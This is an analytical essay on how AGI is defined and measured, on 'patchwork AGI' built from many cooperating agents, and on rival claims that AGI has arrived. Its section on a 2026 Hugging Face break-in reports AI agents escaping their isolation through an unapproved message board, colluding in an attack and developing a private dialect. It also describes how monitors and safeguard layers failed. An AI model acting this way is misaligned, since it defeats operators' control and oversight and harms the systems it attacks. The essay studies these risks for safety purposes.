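Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built the percentage score in *A Definition of AGI* from ten domains, each worth 10 points. They took the domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of research with ability tests.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
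| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 had full marks in two domains and none in another, but a system that was mediocre at everything could have the same total of 57%. GPT-5's whole 30-point improvement on GPT-4 came from seven domains.

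GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. This matters for safety because a system without that ability would have trouble carrying a changed goal from one job to the next. If a developer gave GPT-5 perfect long-term memory, its total score would rise only from 57% to 67%, but one of the reasons for putting off work on goal drift would be much weaker.

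This profile also has gaps. A system gets full marks for matching a well-educated adult, so a model that discovered new theorems would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5. The profile has no domain for cyberattack or biological weapons, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to measure basic cognitive abilities rather than specialised know-how. A developer who wanted a profile of dangerous abilities would have to add those domains and test them separately, as companies already do for their risk thresholds.

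The evidence on newer models is less systematic, but it also shows uneven ability. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra invented its own notation to deal with unfamiliar environments, but discarded it after each task and couldn't build on it later. Huxiu also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

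In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions, but the model worked out how to control the keyboard and wrote six games on its first attempt. He also asked it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. It considered 22 ideas, chose a news service for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments for the first issues. It was too early to know whether the business would make money.

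Mollick called the model "almost" AGI because it still did much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. He found these weaknesses harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. This is a problem for any capability profile, because testers can list only the weaknesses they can describe.

### Surpassing people in enough ways

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that an AI doesn't have to match all human capabilities to become very useful or very dangerous: "it just needs to surpass enough of them". He adds that as AI surpasses people in more ways, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is.

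Pachocki gives two reasons to expect uneven progress. Current training methods usually improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure. Companies also choose which abilities to improve. OpenAI, for example, believes it could make its models better at mathematical research, but it prioritizes automated AI research and alignment research because it considers them more urgent.

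OpenAI's choice matters because skill at AI research can produce other abilities. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, points out that an AI can improve itself at everything without first being better at everything. If System B's programming skills extended to AI research, it might help build a successor that could plan. Its low score for planning would then give developers only temporary protection.

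The word "enough" weakens Pachocki's argument as a guide for developers, because an AI needs different abilities to help with a cyberattack, manipulate an election or sabotage research. Someone has to work out which abilities each harm requires, and risk thresholds are an attempt to do this.

### Many agents at once

A level of general capability normally describes one system, but a company may run thousands of copies of that system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, argue that AGI could first appear as a group of AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. They call this "patchwork AGI". Google DeepMind's technical plan mostly concerns single systems.

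One example is a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent organises the job and sends a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses them by writing code, and the first combines the results. The group can produce the report even if none of its members could do so alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to form for economic reasons. The most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often use cheaper, specialised agents. Shared communication standards let agents from different companies find one another and divide up work. Agents can also exchange information much faster than people, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly instead of going through layers of managers. The groups may also include people, whom the agents hire as specialists for narrow tasks.

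Some invented numbers show how much organisation can add. Suppose a task has three steps, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of solving any given step. An agent working alone has about a 1 in 8 million chance of solving all three. With 700 isolated agents, the chance that at least one finishes is still below 0.01%. But if the agents share every solution, only one of them has to solve each step:

chance that someone solves a step = 1 − 0.995^700 ≈ 97%

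The group then has about a 91% chance of completing all three steps, although no agent has become more capable. This calculation assumes the agents succeed or fail independently. Copies of the same model will often fail in the same way, so the real advantage would probably be smaller.

### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a partial test of the patchwork idea. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation of it in August. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

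InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents pursued goals they could not have achieved alone. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they delegated work to one another. One agent hesitated over an experiment that would make it fail its own task, then apparently agreed to try it for the sake of the group.

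Tomašev and colleagues would call a group of agents a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains to count as general intelligence. The Hugging Face agents showed that a group can do more than its members, but only in cybersecurity and in one incident. They also came from a single company and were taking the same kind of test, whereas the patchwork hypothesis is mainly about agents with complementary skills. So although the incident is good evidence that organisation can make AI more dangerous, it only weakly supports the idea that organisation can produce AGI.

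It also shows a limit of testing one agent at a time. An evaluator who rated a single agent would have learned little about what 700 could do together. Rating the group would also have been difficult, because nobody had planned for it to exist.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards, built around controlled markets in which agents trade services.

| Layer | Examples | Relevance to the incident |
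|---|---|---|
| Market design | Barriers between agents and the outside world, identities linked to legal owners, automatic halts when activity spikes | OpenAI's barriers failed, but any messages between isolated agents would have been a clear reason for a halt |
| Safety of each agent | Alignment training, resistance to malicious prompts, a reliable way to stop the agent | Stopping one agent would have left hundreds of others running |
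| Monitoring and oversight | Maps of which agents communicate, trained human overseers, tools for tracing failures | People could not have read all the records by hand in the time available |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, international standards | One company ran the agents, so it was clearer who was responsible than it would be in a market with many owners |

The market rules include financial penalties. For example, an agent might have to pay a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously. Such penalties affect only agents that stay in the market. OpenAI's agents used a channel that nobody had approved, so a developer would first need to find and close such channels.

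Tomašev and colleagues accept that any single safeguard may fail. They expect layers of safeguards to work together as long as their weaknesses are mostly unrelated. That is hard to ensure when the same model appears in several layers. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it was one of the models involved. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

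Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can watch what the agents send one another. The records did help investigators reconstruct what had happened. But David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, said the agents had developed their own dialect. If dialects like this became common, the messages would be harder to follow.

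DeepMind's technical plan would count the Hugging Face incident as misalignment, provided the agents knew they were acting against OpenAI's wishes. A patchwork AGI made of agents from many companies would be closer to a structural risk, which Shah and colleagues leave out of the plan. Such an AGI could also appear suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues note that a better program for dividing work among agents might quickly make an existing network much more capable.

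### Has AGI arrived?

People also disagree about whether any single system has reached AGI, partly because they use different definitions.

| Source of the definition | Standard | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 4 | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| DeepMind Institute, 2026 | The human brain | All its cognitive capabilities |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Outperforming humans | Most economically valuable work |
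| Mollick, 2026 | As good as most human experts | Most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer |

Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI, in September 2026. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's founding essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The essay adds that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though its authors expect developers to close these gaps soon.

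A system could meet the institute's definition without reaching Level 4, or the reverse. A system that outperformed 99% of skilled adults at most tasks but could not remember what it learned last week could count as an Exceptional AGI, yet the institute would not call it an AGI. The institute would call a system with every human cognitive ability at an ordinary standard an AGI, though it would be well below Level 4. The two definitions differ even though Shane Legg, one of the institute's directors, co-wrote the paper that introduced the ladder.

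Several prominent people have said AGI or superintelligence is already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines two such claims about Astra and notes that neither came with a definition or a test. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports a later claim and a reply to it.

| Person | Claim in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | September: he personally thinks AI has reached AGI | No definition or test |
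| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | September: AGI has arrived | No definition or test |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | September: it is too early to declare AGI | His institute's essay points to failures at basic tasks |
| Ethan Mollick, writer on AI | Claude Fable 5.2 is almost AGI | His own trials of the model |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | November: superintelligence has arrived | No model named |
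| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | November: he doubts Musk's claim | AI still can't drive in all conditions |

Musk was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics that an Anthropic researcher said he had just proved with Claude. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk had picked a task on which AI looked especially strong, and LeCun had picked one on which it looked especially weak. They may also disagree about which tasks count, since driving is physical and many definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive tasks.

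The arrival of AGI would once have triggered a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced that clause. When a journalist asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word was no longer tied to the agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. A date is a safer basis for a contract because both companies can agree on when it has passed.

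Huxiu also argues that the disagreement is evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, because its arrival would end the debate. That doesn't follow, because people who use different definitions could go on disagreeing long after a system had met several of them.

### Whether the milestone matters

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should not expect AGI to arrive at an obvious moment. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon. An explosion left no doubt that the weapon worked, and the bomb soon affected the war. They think AI has no comparable threshold, and that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for safety measures.

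They see a flaw in every common way of defining AGI. A definition based on economic effects describes how society uses AI, so nobody can test a system against it in a laboratory. One based on humanlike thinking requires researchers to observe processes inside the system that they don't know how to measure. One based on test scores encourages developers to raise those scores without necessarily making the system useful. The percentile ladder is closest to the definition based on test scores, while the DeepMind Institute's definition is closer to the one based on humanlike thinking.

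Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, or how well it can solve tasks, from its power, or its ability to change its environment. They argue that people can decide how much power to give a system, however capable it is, by limiting its tools and supervising its actions. They therefore reject the idea that AI becomes uncontrollable at some level of capability.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but the Hugging Face incident makes it less reassuring. OpenAI had tried to limit its agents' power by isolating them, and the agents used their capabilities to get more. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI designed the environment badly, but the better an AI is at finding weaknesses in its environment, the harder it is for people to limit its power.

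Their argument about the economy also has little bearing on sudden harm. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because businesses have to develop products, retrain workers and change how they operate. A criminal group doesn't have to wait for any of this before using a model in a cyberattack.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger on announcements. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its cybersecurity rating, and Brockman's view that AGI had arrived triggered no additional safeguard. They do want early warning of recursive self-improvement, which they say could arrive well before or after AGI. Such a warning would require measuring how much AI contributes to AI research, whatever its level of general capability.

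### Plans that still have to recognise a level

Shah and colleagues can answer much of the criticism by saying that a developer doesn't need to know when AGI arrives if it can apply its safeguards at any time. They can say this because they favour methods that developers can add quickly to their existing training. For example, a company can monitor its agents today and keep doing so as they improve, without settling whether they have reached Level 3 or Level 4.

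The reply is weaker when a safeguard is expensive, as OpenAI's internal monitoring is. A company unwilling to pay for such monitoring on every model would have to decide which models needed it, and it could base that decision on particular abilities, such as hacking or evading oversight, instead of a general level of capability.

A ban on superintelligence has the same problem, because someone has to decide which systems it covers. If the Future of Life Institute's text became law, Musk's claim and LeCun's reply would be arguments about whether a company had broken it. Aguirre's proposal of strict liability for full AGI would lead to similar disputes in court. Scher and colleagues avoid these disputes only by limiting training computation instead.

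Plans to hand alignment research over to AI also depend on recognising the right moment. A developer who relied on an automated researcher too early might accept bad research, and one who waited too long would lose time. The developer could not tell from a declaration of AGI whether the system was ready to do this research.

Even DeepMind's plan depends on someone recognising when a deferred risk, such as goal drift, has become plausible enough to work on. The monitoring that already runs on every model won't necessarily show when that has happened.

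Developers could look for a single measure that is easier to agree on than AGI. According to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt a shared measure based on perplexity to help control the pace of development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

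Companies could compare their models' perplexity fairly if they used the same test text and scoring method. But perplexity would hide much of what a general capability level hides. Later training might make a model far better at hacking, or better tools might give it new abilities, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that ran 1,200 copies of a model would also report the same perplexity as a company that ran one copy.
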